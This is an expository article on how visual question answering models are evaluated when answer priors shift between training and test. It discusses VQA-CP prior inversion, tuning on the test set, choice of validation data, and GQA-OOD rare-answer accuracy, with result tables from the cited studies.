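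Examples can mislead in the same way. Cadene and colleagues show that the answer to "Is this person skiing?" is mostly "yes" in training and "no" in the test, and that RUBi answers "no" 80% of the time. RUBi could be detecting that the skis are missing, as they suggest for one photograph, but a model that inverted the training prior would also answer mostly "no". Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often RUBi answers "yes" when the person is skiing.

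### Testing the same model on held-out training questions

A model that has inverted its priors should do badly on questions like those it trained on. An evaluator can check for this by holding back some training questions at random and testing the finished model on them. Teney and colleagues held back 8,000 questions from VQA-CP, as *Actively Seeking and Learning from Live Data* (2019) had done.

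| Program | Held-out training questions, yes/no | VQA-CP test, yes/no | VQA v2 after retraining, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guesser | 70.10% | 25.87% | 65.55% |
| Inverted guesser | 55.36% | 83.25% | 64.11% |
| UpDn | 79.45% | 42.98% | 77.66% |
| UpDn, top answer forbidden | 44.12% | 82.44% | 48.22% |

The inverted guesser scores 14.7 points lower than the plain one on the held-out questions. Most researchers instead report the accuracy of a second copy of the model, trained on VQA v2, and on that measure the inverted guesser scores only 1.4 points lower.

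Retraining on VQA v2 hides the problem because its priors are more even. Suppose "yes" is correct for a share p of a question type. Ignoring partial marks, on new questions with the same priors the plain guesser scores p² + (1 − p)² and the inverted guesser scores 2p(1 − p), a difference of (1 − 2p)². If p is 20%, the inverted guesser scores 36 points lower, but if p is 45%, it scores only one point lower because inverting an almost even prior barely changes it.

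The same thing happens with trained models. One that Teney and colleagues trained partly on mismatched images scored 10.5 points below UpDn overall on the held-out questions, and 2.7 points below after retraining on VQA v2. Forbidding the top answer, by contrast, clearly lowers accuracy whatever the priors are, so the damage still shows after retraining.

On yes/no questions, the sign of inversion is a much higher score on the test than on held-out questions. A drop in the held-out score alone does not prove inversion. In the dog example, a model that switches from always answering "no" to following its detector, which is right 80% of the time, also drops from 90% to 80% in training conditions, but it scores 80% on the test too.

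Only two of the nine published methods in the comparison had scores on held-out questions. The model from *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* got 69.23% on held-out yes/no questions and 59.74% on the test. The other, which trains on pairs of similar examples with different answers, got 77.8% and 64.5%. Both still leaned towards the training answers, so the audit does not show that every method inverts. The published scores for the other seven methods are not enough to tell whether they do.

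### What to report

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training questions and the shifted-prior test. They reject retraining on VQA v2 as a way to measure in-distribution accuracy. They also recommend concentrating on "other" questions, where guessing scores almost nothing. Small improvements should be averaged over several random seeds, which determine a model's starting point and the order of its training examples.

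Researchers should also tune the ordinary model as carefully as the new method. The audit's results for models trained only on "other" questions show why:

| Method | Its own ordinary model | With the method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actively Seeking*, which consults extra data for each question | 31.09% | 34.25% | 3.2 |
| Gradient supervision, which trains on pairs of similar examples | 43.33% | 44.70% | 1.4 |
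| Unshuffling, which divides the training data into groups | 43.33% | 48.06% | 4.7 |
| UpDn, as trained for the audit | 45.96% | | |

The ordinary models range from 31% to 46%, a wider spread than any method's gain. The audit's plain UpDn beats two of the three methods. A new method could easily appear several points better because it was compared with an old, poorly tuned model.

The audit does not fully meet its own standard. One reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* asked for a measure of statistical significance, but the paper's main table still gives single scores. The main findings rest on gaps of 10 to 40 points, too large to come from chance variation between runs, but the differences in the table above are less certain.

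### Whether to drop yes/no and number questions

Leaving out yes/no and number questions removes much of the reward for inversion, but it also discards almost half of the VQA-CP test. Counting requires a model to find every object of a kind, so a test without number questions doesn't measure an ability that depends heavily on the image. Shrestha and colleagues point out that their methods all scored only 11% to 14% on number questions, an informative failure that wasn't visible in the overall score.

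Counting may also involve a different shortcut. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, examined how several models represent numbers internally. The representations usually lie in order, from one object to many. After training on VQA-CP v2, where "2" is far more common than "1", the representation of "2" moved out of place. Zhao and Jiang trace the distortion to the image features rather than the question. If they are right, a test restricted to "other" questions would not detect this shortcut.

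Scoring "other" questions separately is different from training on them alone. Teney and colleagues accept both, and training on "other" questions alone roughly halves the training time. But nobody would use a model that has never seen a yes/no question, and such a model may answer "other" questions differently from one trained on all question types.

Guessing can also work on "other" questions, since a question about color may have only a few plausible answers. It is better to leave yes/no and number questions out of the headline VQA-CP score, report their scores separately alongside the inverted guesser's, and use matched pairs or a percentage split to test how well a model answers them.

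### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Researchers still use VQA-CP v2, and four recent papers show which of the old habits remain. All four apply their methods to UpDn:

- Peng and Wei (2025), in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*, train a model to imitate D-VQA, an earlier model with reduced bias.
- Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QIRL*, generate images unrelated to the question and train the model to give the usual answer a low score when it sees them.
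- Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, model how objects in an image relate to each other and train against a network that generates artificial features.
- Zhao and Jiang use separate bias models for yes/no, number and "other" questions.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall | VQA v2, yes/no |
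|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 39.74% | 81.18% |
| Inverted guesser | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 64.11% |
| Peng and Wei | 89.18% | 55.86% | 50.98% | 62.86% | 82.65% |
| Xu and colleagues | 88.91% | 51.60% | 51.44% | 61.73% | 82.75% |
| Li and colleagues | 89.14% | 42.66% | 50.43% | 60.23% | 82.95% |
| Zhao and Jiang | 89.19% | 52.63% | 50.21% | 61.94% | 72.42% |

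All four papers report the three kinds of question separately, as papers did before the audit. The audit recommended concentrating on "other" questions, but the papers still rank methods mainly by overall accuracy. Roughly nine tenths of each method's overall gain over UpDn comes from yes/no and number questions. On number questions, one method scores below the inverted guesser, and the others score 2 to 7 points above it. On "other" questions, the gain over UpDn is about 4 or 5 points, which is a better estimate of progress since 2018 than the overall gain.

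The yes/no scores look suspicious because each method scores 6 to 17 points higher on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, although both sets of test questions come from the same collection and VQA-CP is supposed to be harder. A model that had only discarded its priors should do about equally well on both. The higher scores on VQA-CP, where the test answers reverse the training pattern, suggest that the models favor answers that were rare in training. This is an inference, since each method was trained separately for the two datasets. Testing the VQA-CP models on questions held out from their training set would settle it, but the papers use VQA v2 for their in-distribution scores.

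The formula Zhao and Jiang use shows how such a lean could arise. Their bias models find answers that are easy to guess, and the method lowers the main model's target score for those answers. If a bias model gives the correct answer a probability of 73%, the target falls from 1 to 0.24, and at 88% it falls to 0.04. So when "no" is both correct and easy to guess, training pushes the main model's score for "no" towards zero. Zhao and Jiang report that their method is less accurate overall than UpDn on VQA v2 (58.05% compared with 63.48%), and they criticize other papers for leaving out this comparison.

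Some researchers also still tune on the test set. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) objected to this, but Zhao and Jiang, as well as Peng and Wei, later compared settings by their VQA-CP v2 scores.

The main tables in all four papers give single scores with no measure of variation. Zhao and Jiang's lead over the next-best UpDn method in their table is 0.07 points. When Cadene and colleagues trained RUBi with five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.51 points, so a lead that small could easily disappear with another seed.

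Some comparisons contain errors. Peng and Wei's table of VQA v2 results lists VQA-CP scores for RUBi and three other methods. It gives RUBi 44.23%, although Cadene and colleagues reported 61.16% on VQA v2 with their own base model. Xu and colleagues give their accuracy on "other" questions as 51.44% in one table and 50.44% in another, and the lower figure fits their overall score better. Xu's and Li's teams also list the audit's mismatched-image model as an ordinary competitor, though Teney and colleagues built it to expose weaknesses in the benchmark.

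Xu and colleagues also report a score of 65.03% for a version of their model that can decline to answer when the image seems unrelated to the question. Their measure counts every refusal as correct, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. The figure is therefore not comparable with ordinary accuracy.

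## Choosing settings when validation and test answers differ

VQA-CP has a training set and a test set but no validation set, so researchers need other data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Most have used the test set. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues list 16 methods and mark 14 of them as tuned on the test set. Benchmark builders agree that this has to stop, but some offer a validation set whose answers shift in the same way as the test set's, while others allow only validation data with the training priors.

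Choosing settings by test score is bad practice on any benchmark, because the winning setting wins partly by luck. Luck is a minor concern on VQA-CP, where the test set has about 220,000 questions and the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.1 points. The larger problem is that the test scores reveal which way the priors have moved, and a researcher can exploit that by tuning even a single setting.

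### Tuning one setting on the test

The audit in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* demonstrates this with a method called the random-image regularizer. A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that discourages some unwanted habit, in this case answering from the question alone. The auditors first trained UpDn in the usual way for 25 epochs. They then continued training on batches that contained each question twice, once with its own image and once with an image borrowed from another question. The loss was

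L(question, own image) + λ · P(correct answer | question, random image)

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the probability that the model still assigns to the original answer when given the wrong image. Since that image does not support the answer, any confidence in the answer presumably comes from the question. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

The second term does more than remove a preference for common answers. A random image carries no information about the original answer, so for one question type the average penalty is

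Σ p_train(a) · s(a), summed over all answers a

where s(a) is the probability that the model gives to answer a. Suppose "no" is correct for 90% of the training questions. A model that answers "no" to the mismatched pairs pays 0.9, an undecided model pays 0.5, and a model that answers "yes" pays only 0.1. The penalty is therefore lowest for a model that always gives the rarest answer, which is inversion. The ordinary loss pulls the other way, and λ decides which of them wins. The penalty can also fall on correct answers. Most photographs contain no dog, so "no" is usually the right answer to "Is there a dog" for a random photograph too.

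The table shows what happened at three weights. A weight of 0 is ordinary UpDn.

| Weight λ | Held-out training questions, overall | Test, overall | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% |
| 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |

Increasing the weight from 5 to 12 raises overall test accuracy by more than 4 points, which puts this simple method ahead of all nine published methods in the audit's comparison. The gain comes entirely from yes/no and number questions. Accuracy falls by almost 2 points on "other" questions and by 5 points on the held-out training questions.

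A researcher who tunes on overall test accuracy will choose a weight of 12, and one who tunes only on the test's "other" questions will choose 5. On the held-out questions, a weight of 0, which means not using the method, does better than either. At a weight of 12, the model gets 83.89% of the yes/no questions right in the test but 64.22% of those held out from training, so it has clearly inverted its priors. At a weight of 5, its yes/no accuracy is also higher in the test, by about 4 points.

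Deciding when to stop training can have a similar effect. According to the audit, if random guesses can beat a trained model on some questions, a model may get its best test score early, before it has learned much. Someone who keeps the model from the epoch with the best test score could then end up with an undertrained one.

### The case for a validation set that shifts like the test

In *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues object to tuning on either the test set or data without a shift. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, measures accuracy on rare answers and has separate validation and test questions chosen by the same rule.

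The argument for this design is that developers want a robust model and cannot identify one from in-distribution data. In the counting test described earlier, the model that scored best on validation was far behind on the test. The random-image regularizer at a weight of 5 improved accuracy on "other" questions by 2 points, but anyone choosing settings based on the held-out questions would have rejected that setting. An official shifted validation set also gives every research team the same information and keeps the test questions unseen. People who deploy a model also sometimes know what will change. For example, a hospital opening a clinic in another city can find out how common each disease is there.

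The design's weakness shows when the shift reverses the priors. In the earlier example, "yes" is correct for 10% of the training questions and 90% of the test questions, and the model has a detector that is right 80% of the time. Suppose a developer has to choose among three strengths of a bias-reduction method.

| Strength | What the model does | Validation with training priors | Validation with test priors | Validation with half "yes", half "no" |
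|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Always answers "no" | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | Follows its detector | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong | Always answers "yes" | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Validation with the training priors selects the weak version and validation with the test priors selects the strong one, so both miss the only model that uses the image. Validation on the balanced set selects that model, as would comparing each model's lower score on the first two sets and choosing the model for which it is highest. For VQA-CP, a validation set with the test's priors would therefore have ended the bad practice of looking at the test questions but kept most of the reward for inversion.

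Kervadec and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting each model's accuracy on common answers, which would be low for a model that was simply biased toward rare ones. But this only exposes the problem in the results. A developer who selects by accuracy on rare answers alone can still end up with such a model.

### The case for validating on the training priors

Si and colleagues argue that nobody should have information about the shifted distribution before the final evaluation, since nobody has it in real use. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, has nine shifted test sets, each aimed at a different shortcut. Its only official validation set has the same distribution as the training data.

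They also measured how much the choice of validation data matters. They trained three models, saved each one after every epoch, and picked the best epoch in three ways: by accuracy on the shifted test sets, on shifted validation sets built by the same rules, and on the in-distribution validation set. One of the models is UpDn with SSL, which, like the random-image regularizer, trains on questions paired with the wrong images. The table gives average accuracy on the nine test sets over four seeds.

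| Model | Epoch chosen on shifted test sets | Epoch chosen on shifted validation sets | Epoch chosen on in-distribution validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 47.08% | 46.96% | 46.80% |
| UpDn with SSL | 47.32% | 47.22% | 45.62% |
| LXMERT | 53.97% | 53.88% | 53.88% |

SSL scores about a quarter of a point higher than plain UpDn when Si and colleagues choose the epoch using shifted data, but 1.2 points lower when they use in-distribution data. They conclude that SSL is not very robust and that its high scores elsewhere came from fitting the test. On VQA-CP v2, where they had to select on the test set, SSL leads UpDn by 16 points.

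Another possible reading is that the SSL model was about as good as UpDn on the shifted tests at some epoch, but in-distribution validation didn't identify that epoch. Kervadec and colleagues would predict this. We can't tell from the experiment which reading is right, because both would produce the same numbers. The experiment does show that SSL needs shifted data to find a good stopping point, which is a practical drawback for anyone who doesn't have such data.

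The first two columns differ by only about 0.1 points, so nearly all the advantage of selecting on the test set comes from knowing the kind of shift rather than from seeing the actual test questions. This supports the objection to shifted validation sets. But for UpDn and LXMERT the advantage is under 0.3 points in total, far less than the effects on VQA-CP. One likely reason is that no single trick, such as inverting the priors of each question type, works on all nine test sets. The experiment also varied only the epoch, and tuning the strength of a method could matter more.

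For their counting test, Dancette and colleagues took the same position as Si's team, and they also refused to weight training examples by how common each answer is in the test. They tuned each model on validation data with the training priors, although comparing the models on that data would have ranked them wrongly.

In-distribution data may therefore be good enough for tuning a method but not for deciding whether to use it. The audit notes that researchers found held-out training questions suitable for choosing settings in one case and for early stopping in another. But in its results for models trained only on "other" questions, Unshuffling had the largest gain on the test and lost 0.8 points on held-out questions, so in-distribution validation would have rejected it.

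### Selection rules for new domains

Researchers in domain generalization face the same choice. They train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a new one, such as training on photographs and paintings and testing on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem and requires assumptions about how the test data will relate to the training data. They consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings.

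They compared three rules:

- Hold back part of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain is similar to the training domains.
- Leave out one training domain at a time, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains in the way that they differ from one another.
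- Use the oracle mentioned earlier, which chooses by accuracy on data from the test domain. They allow it 20 queries per method and forbid early stopping.

The query limit restricts how much information from the test set the oracle can use. Because a researcher can try only a few settings, an oracle score can be too low as well as too high. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding random noise to the reported scores as an alternative to the limit.

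"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports tests of nine training methods on seven image datasets. In six of the datasets, the images change between domains but the relation between image and label probably doesn't. The seventh, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits in two classes. A digit's color helps predict its class, but the relation between color and class differs between domains, so this dataset is the closest of the seven to a shifted-prior test. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain.

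| Selection rule | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out parts of the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% |

The choice of rule changes the average for ordinary training by only 2 points on the other six datasets, but on Colored MNIST it changes the result by 24 points and determines whether IRM looks useful. IRM leads ordinary training by almost 12 points with the oracle, but the two methods tie at about chance when settings are chosen on held-out parts of the training domains. A researcher who compared IRM's oracle score with that of an ordinary model tuned without an oracle would find a lead of 18 points, a third of which came from the difference in tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn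 against this kind of comparison and ask researchers to label oracle results clearly.

### When in-distribution accuracy is a good guide

In-distribution validation relies on the models that do best on familiar data also doing best under a shift, and earlier studies had suggested that they normally do. Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data almost always rose together. Wenzel and colleagues later found a clear trend on only some datasets, but they never saw one accuracy fall as the other rose.

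Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found trade-offs between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under a distribution shift. Their main example uses Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each and training for 1 to 10 epochs. They also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with an extra loss term that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. For many of the pretrained networks, accuracy under the shift rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell as in-distribution accuracy kept rising. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets.

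Teney, Oh and colleagues also showed how the earlier studies could have missed the trade-off. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for exactly ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared. These models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy under the shift varied widely. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy before looking for a trade-off has the same effect. They criticize a study that tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, got 98–99% for all of them, and then reported no correlation.

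Accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the test distribution can move in opposite directions when a model uses a shortcut that misleads in the test. In a simple linear model, adding such a feature provably lowers the error on the training distribution and, if the shift is large enough, raises it on the test distribution. The two accuracies are expected to rise together under mild shifts and to trade off under strong ones, which shifted-prior tests create by design. Under extreme shifts, no model is expected to do well.

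In-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shifted priors can rise together, depending on how the candidate models differ. Replacing an 80% accurate detector with a 95% accurate one raises both, while changing only the threshold raises one and lowers the other. In Si's experiment, LXMERT beats UpDn by about 7 points whichever data are used to choose the epoch, probably because it extracts more from the images. The weight of the random-image regularizer mostly changes how strongly the model favors common answers, so in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide for choosing it.

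More training data may not solve the problem. Teney, Oh and colleagues argue that extra examples from a biased distribution are just as biased. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), which studies predictions from tables of data, reports that from around a million training examples in its experiments, the choice of validation data matters more as the training set grows. Choosing settings by in-distribution accuracy then increasingly favors larger networks, although their size brings only limited gains under the shift.

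### Recent attempts to select without shifted data

*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) looked back at six searches for the best setting of models that outline structures in medical images. In five of them, the setting that scored best on in-distribution validation was not the best on at least one shifted test set. In one search, for example, a learning rate of 0.001 scored best on validation, but 0.003 scored best on two of the test sets. The differences in accuracy were small, however, and each search had several test sets, so some disagreement would occur by chance even if validation were a good guide.

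Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 versions of a small network for each task and measured the correlation between the versions' ranking on validation data and their ranking on shifted data. They call this correlation rank transfer. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For tasks about the properties of molecules, rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77, even when the test molecules had unfamiliar structures. It was 0.19 for predicting the effects of new drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two tasks about proteins. On the second protein task, the version that did best on the shifted data was typically four times as wide as the one that did best on the validation data, and had about twice the learning rate.

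A score computed from the trained network itself, without any validation data, was meant to fill this gap. On most of the tasks, the score, which was based on the size of the network's internal activations, was related to how much accuracy a model would lose. But it did not reliably pick the best model, and combining it with validation made selection significantly worse on the task with the lowest rank transfer. On the other protein task it beat validation in all 20 repetitions, but the chosen networks had mostly collapsed and gave nearly the same output for every protein. That output happened to have a low average error under the shift, much as always answering "yes" scores well when most answers are "yes".

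A small drop in accuracy between two datasets is also a poor goal in itself, because a model that is equally bad on both has no drop. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tested measures for choosing the image classifiers with the smallest drop. At the thresholds it tested for excluding weak models, these measures were no more useful than the error on ordinary data. Without a threshold they were more useful, so the result depends on how the experiment handles weak models. The study used small networks and artificially corrupted pictures, so its findings may not carry over to changes in answer priors.

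None of these alternatives is reliable enough to replace validation data. The most useful suggestion for a builder is Nagarsekar's advice to report rank transfer, compare the selection rule with simple baselines, and check the chosen model for collapse. On a shifted-prior test, the equivalent check is to count how often the model gives each answer.

### Validating on a different shift

A compromise is to validate on data whose answer priors differ from those of both the training and test sets. Developers then learn that the priors may change, but not how they change in the test set. Holding out one training domain at a time for validation is a version of this.

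Choosing settings by their performance under one shift helps only if robustness to that shift carries over to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found no general tendency for this. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on the dataset it was learning from and on seven others. Models that do well on familiar data tend to do well elsewhere too, so the researchers removed this common factor. They predicted accuracy on each of the seven datasets from in-distribution accuracy and kept the difference between the actual and predicted values. They then checked whether these differences rose and fell together across datasets.

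Scores on two unfamiliar datasets sometimes rose together, and sometimes one rose as the other fell. Scores on the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. One model, OPT with 30 billion parameters, averaged 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Boglioni and colleagues used at most 128 training examples per run and studied only one task, so the result may not hold for models trained on hundreds of thousands of questions.

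*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared two kinds of validation data on a task that required recognizing new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a blue cube after training on blue balls and red cubes. Validating on one combination held out from training usually worked less well than validating on ordinary held-out data. But ordinary validation still fell 9.26% short of an oracle on average, and a single held-out combination is a narrow basis for choosing a model.

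Changes in answer priors are more alike than the shifts in these two studies, so there is more reason to expect robustness to carry over. A builder could draw new priors at random for each question type, once for validation and again for the test. For yes/no questions, "yes" would become more common in some types and less common in others. If the draws favored neither answer, a model that inverted its training priors would average about 50% across many types, while one that followed a detector that is 80% accurate would still get 80%. Validation would favor models that use the image, without revealing the direction of the test's shift. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large set of questions about images, and it requires enough questions with rare answers to build two shifted sets.

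### Publishing the whole curve

Researchers can also report both in-distribution and shifted accuracy for every setting they tried, instead of choosing one. The audit does this for the random-image regularizer. The following results are for models trained and tested only on "other" questions.

| Weight λ | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.14% | 45.96% |
| 1 | 58.19% | 46.60% |
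| 2 | 57.52% | 47.85% |
| 3 | 57.60% | 47.79% |
| 4 | 56.89% | 47.95% |
| 5 | 56.81% | 47.77% |
| 6 | 56.27% | 47.52% |
| 8 | 54.93% | 47.01% |
| 10 | 54.07% | 46.72% |
| 12 | 53.27% | 46.20% |

The method helps on these questions, but by 2 points at most. Accuracy falls on both sets when the weight exceeds about 5. Weights from 2 to 5 differ by less than 0.2 points on the test, too little to tell apart without repeated runs. Rank transfer across the ten weights is 0.07, so the order of their scores on held-out questions barely predicts their order on the test.

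A user can combine the two columns according to how often they expect the priors to shift. Compared with a weight of 0, a weight of 3 lowers the score on familiar questions by 1.54 points and raises the score on shifted ones by 1.83. The higher weight is therefore worth using if more than about 46% of the questions come from shifted conditions like those in the test. Ordinary training is better if the user expects the priors to stay mostly the same.

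Based on the curve, a researcher could also tune without the test set by choosing the largest weight that lowers in-distribution accuracy by no more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 2 points, this rule selects a weight of 3, close to the best. But 2 points is easy to pick after seeing the results, so the researcher would have to set the limit in advance.

Curves make it harder to rank methods. If one method has higher shifted accuracy than another at every level of in-distribution accuracy, it is clearly better, but if their curves cross, the choice depends on how much in-distribution accuracy the user needs. Publishing a curve also requires running every setting on the test, and other researchers can then copy the setting that scored best. Their scores would then be tuned on the test even if they never looked at it.

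### Matching the claim to the selection data

Researchers should choose the selection rule before they see any test scores, and apply the same rule to the ordinary model. What they can claim from the results is limited by the rule they chose.

| How the researcher chooses settings | What this reveals about the test | What a good test score can support |
|---|---|---|
| By score on the test set | Its priors, and which settings suit its exact questions | The method can reach this score if someone already knows the right setting |
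| On validation data shifted like the test | The direction and size of the shift, but not the test questions | The method works on new questions when developers know how the priors will change |
| On validation data with a different shift | That priors may change, but not how | Settings chosen for one shift also work for another |
| On held-out training questions | Nothing | The method withstands this shift without advance warning |
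| No single choice, with the whole curve published | The test score of every setting | The method offers a certain trade-off between familiar and shifted questions |

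## Testing on rare answers without altering the training data

An evaluator can also leave the training data unchanged and score a model separately on the test questions whose correct answers are rare. Kervadec and colleagues built the GQA-OOD benchmark this way in *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* All three bias-reduction methods they tested on it made the model worse at rare answers, although a version of one had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 12 points.

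### How GQA-OOD finds the rare answers

GQA-OOD reorganizes GQA, a set of about 1.7 million questions that software generated from scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in a photograph, their attributes and how they relate. GQA sorts its questions into groups much narrower than VQA-CP's question types. Questions about the color of roses and questions about the color of violets are in separate groups, so "red" can be a common answer in one and a rare answer in the other.

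The benchmark keeps GQA's usual training set and changes only the validation and test sets, in three steps:

1. Sort the questions into their groups.
2. Measure how evenly the answers in each group are spread, and keep only the uneven groups. The measure is normalized entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log d, where p(a) is the share of the group's questions with answer a, and d is the number of different answers. It is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when there is only one. A group stays if its value is below 0.9.
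3. Within each remaining group, put an answer in the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer. All other answers form the head.

Head accuracy is a model's accuracy on questions with head answers, and tail accuracy is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose 50 questions ask for the color of a rose and have five different answers:

| Answer | Questions | Count divided by average | Part |
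|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 3.0 | Head |
| White | 11 | 1.1 | Tail |
| Pink | 5 | 0.5 | Tail |
| Yellow | 3 | 0.3 | Tail |
| Blue | 1 | 0.1 | Tail |

The normalized entropy is 0.69, so the group stays. If the counts were 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6, it would be 0.97 and the group would be dropped. The average count is 10 and the cutoff is therefore 12, which puts white in the tail even though it is the second most common answer. A program that always answers "red" scores 100% on the head and 0% on the tail, while one that always answers "white" scores 0% on the head and 55% on the tail. A model can therefore still raise its tail score by avoiding the most common answer.

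The validation set has 51,045 questions, 17,163 of them in the tail. The final test has only 2,796 questions in 471 groups, or about six per group. In groups that small, a common answer can look rare by chance. It is therefore better to judge rarity by counting answers in the training set, which is also where the model learned its priors.

### Whether tail accuracy detects a biased model

To check the measure, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on GQA's balanced training set, in which the dataset's makers had evened out the answers somewhat, and separately on the original unbalanced set. Since the unbalanced set is ten times larger, they split it into ten parts, trained on each and averaged the results. The table gives scores on validation questions, with the tail defined at three cutoffs.

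| Training data | Overall accuracy | Tail, usual cutoff | Tail, cutoff of 0.5 | Tail, strictest cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60.7% | 45.4% | 33.8% | 24.6% |
| Unbalanced | 59.8% | 41.9% | 29.5% | 18.3% |
| Difference in points | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The two versions have nearly the same overall accuracy but differ in tail accuracy, and the difference grows as the cutoff gets stricter. Tail accuracy therefore responds to the bias it was designed to find. But balanced data also contain more examples of rare answers, so the version trained on them may have become better at recognizing blue roses as well as less inclined to guess "red". Tail accuracy does not distinguish these two improvements.

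### Results on common and rare answers

The next table shows the final test results for two blind programs and five models that use the image. LXMERT is the only one of the five pre-trained on a large collection of images and text.

| Model | Head | Tail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 24.1% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| Blind model | 34.8% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| UpDn | 49.1% | 42.1% | 46.4% |
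| MCAN | 53.4% | 46.5% | 50.8% |
| BAN4 | 51.9% | 47.2% | 50.2% |
| MMN | 55.5% | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% | 54.6% |

Kervadec and colleagues conclude that models fail dramatically on rare answers, but much of the drop in accuracy could come from common answers being easier to guess. LXMERT's accuracy is 7.9 points lower on the tail than on the head, while the blind model's is 10.8 points lower. On both head and tail questions, LXMERT covers about a third of the distance between the blind model's score and 100%. For each of the other four models, the share covered is also about the same on head and tail, within a few points. An evaluator should therefore always report a blind model's head and tail accuracy.

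The kinds of mistakes LXMERT makes are stronger evidence of bias. The model gives a head answer to 25% of the tail questions at the usual cutoff and to 42% at a cutoff of 0.3. On the rarest answers, most models score about 30 points below their overall accuracy.

The test is too small to rank models finely. With 1,063 tail questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions come from only 330 photographs and a model that misreads one photograph may get several questions wrong. The results do not show that MMN is especially weak on rare answers, since it trails LXMERT by 1.8 points on the tail and 2.2 points on the head. Kervadec and colleagues nevertheless point out that MMN matches LXMERT on GQA as a whole, at 59.6%, but struggles more with rare answers.

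*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* uses a larger version of the split, with about 10,000 rare-answer questions. It leaves out questions with a fixed choice of answers and averages each result over five training runs. LXMERT scored 65.5% on in-distribution questions and 47.1% on rare answers, and UpDn scored 63.2% and 43.7%. These gaps of 18 to 20 points are more than twice as large as those on the original test, perhaps partly because random guesses are often right on the excluded questions.

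### Bias-reduction methods on rare answers

Kervadec and colleagues added three bias-reduction methods to UpDn: RUBi, Learned-Mixin and bias product. Bias product is a simpler version of Learned-Mixin that always gives the training prior its full weight, which means fixing g at 1 in the earlier formula.

| Method | GQA-OOD head | GQA-OOD tail | VQA-CP v2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 49.1% | 42.1% | 40.1% |
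| RUBi | 40.8% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| RUBi, keeping its question-only branch | 49.4% | 42.1% | 47.6% |
| Learned-Mixin | 35.9% | 32.2% | 52.0% |
| Bias product | 34.5% | 30.8% | 39.9% |

Learned-Mixin has the best score on VQA-CP and nearly the worst on rare answers in GQA, but the two scores come from different versions of the method. The VQA-CP score matches the version with the extra penalty. Kervadec and colleagues left that penalty out on GQA because it made the results worse.

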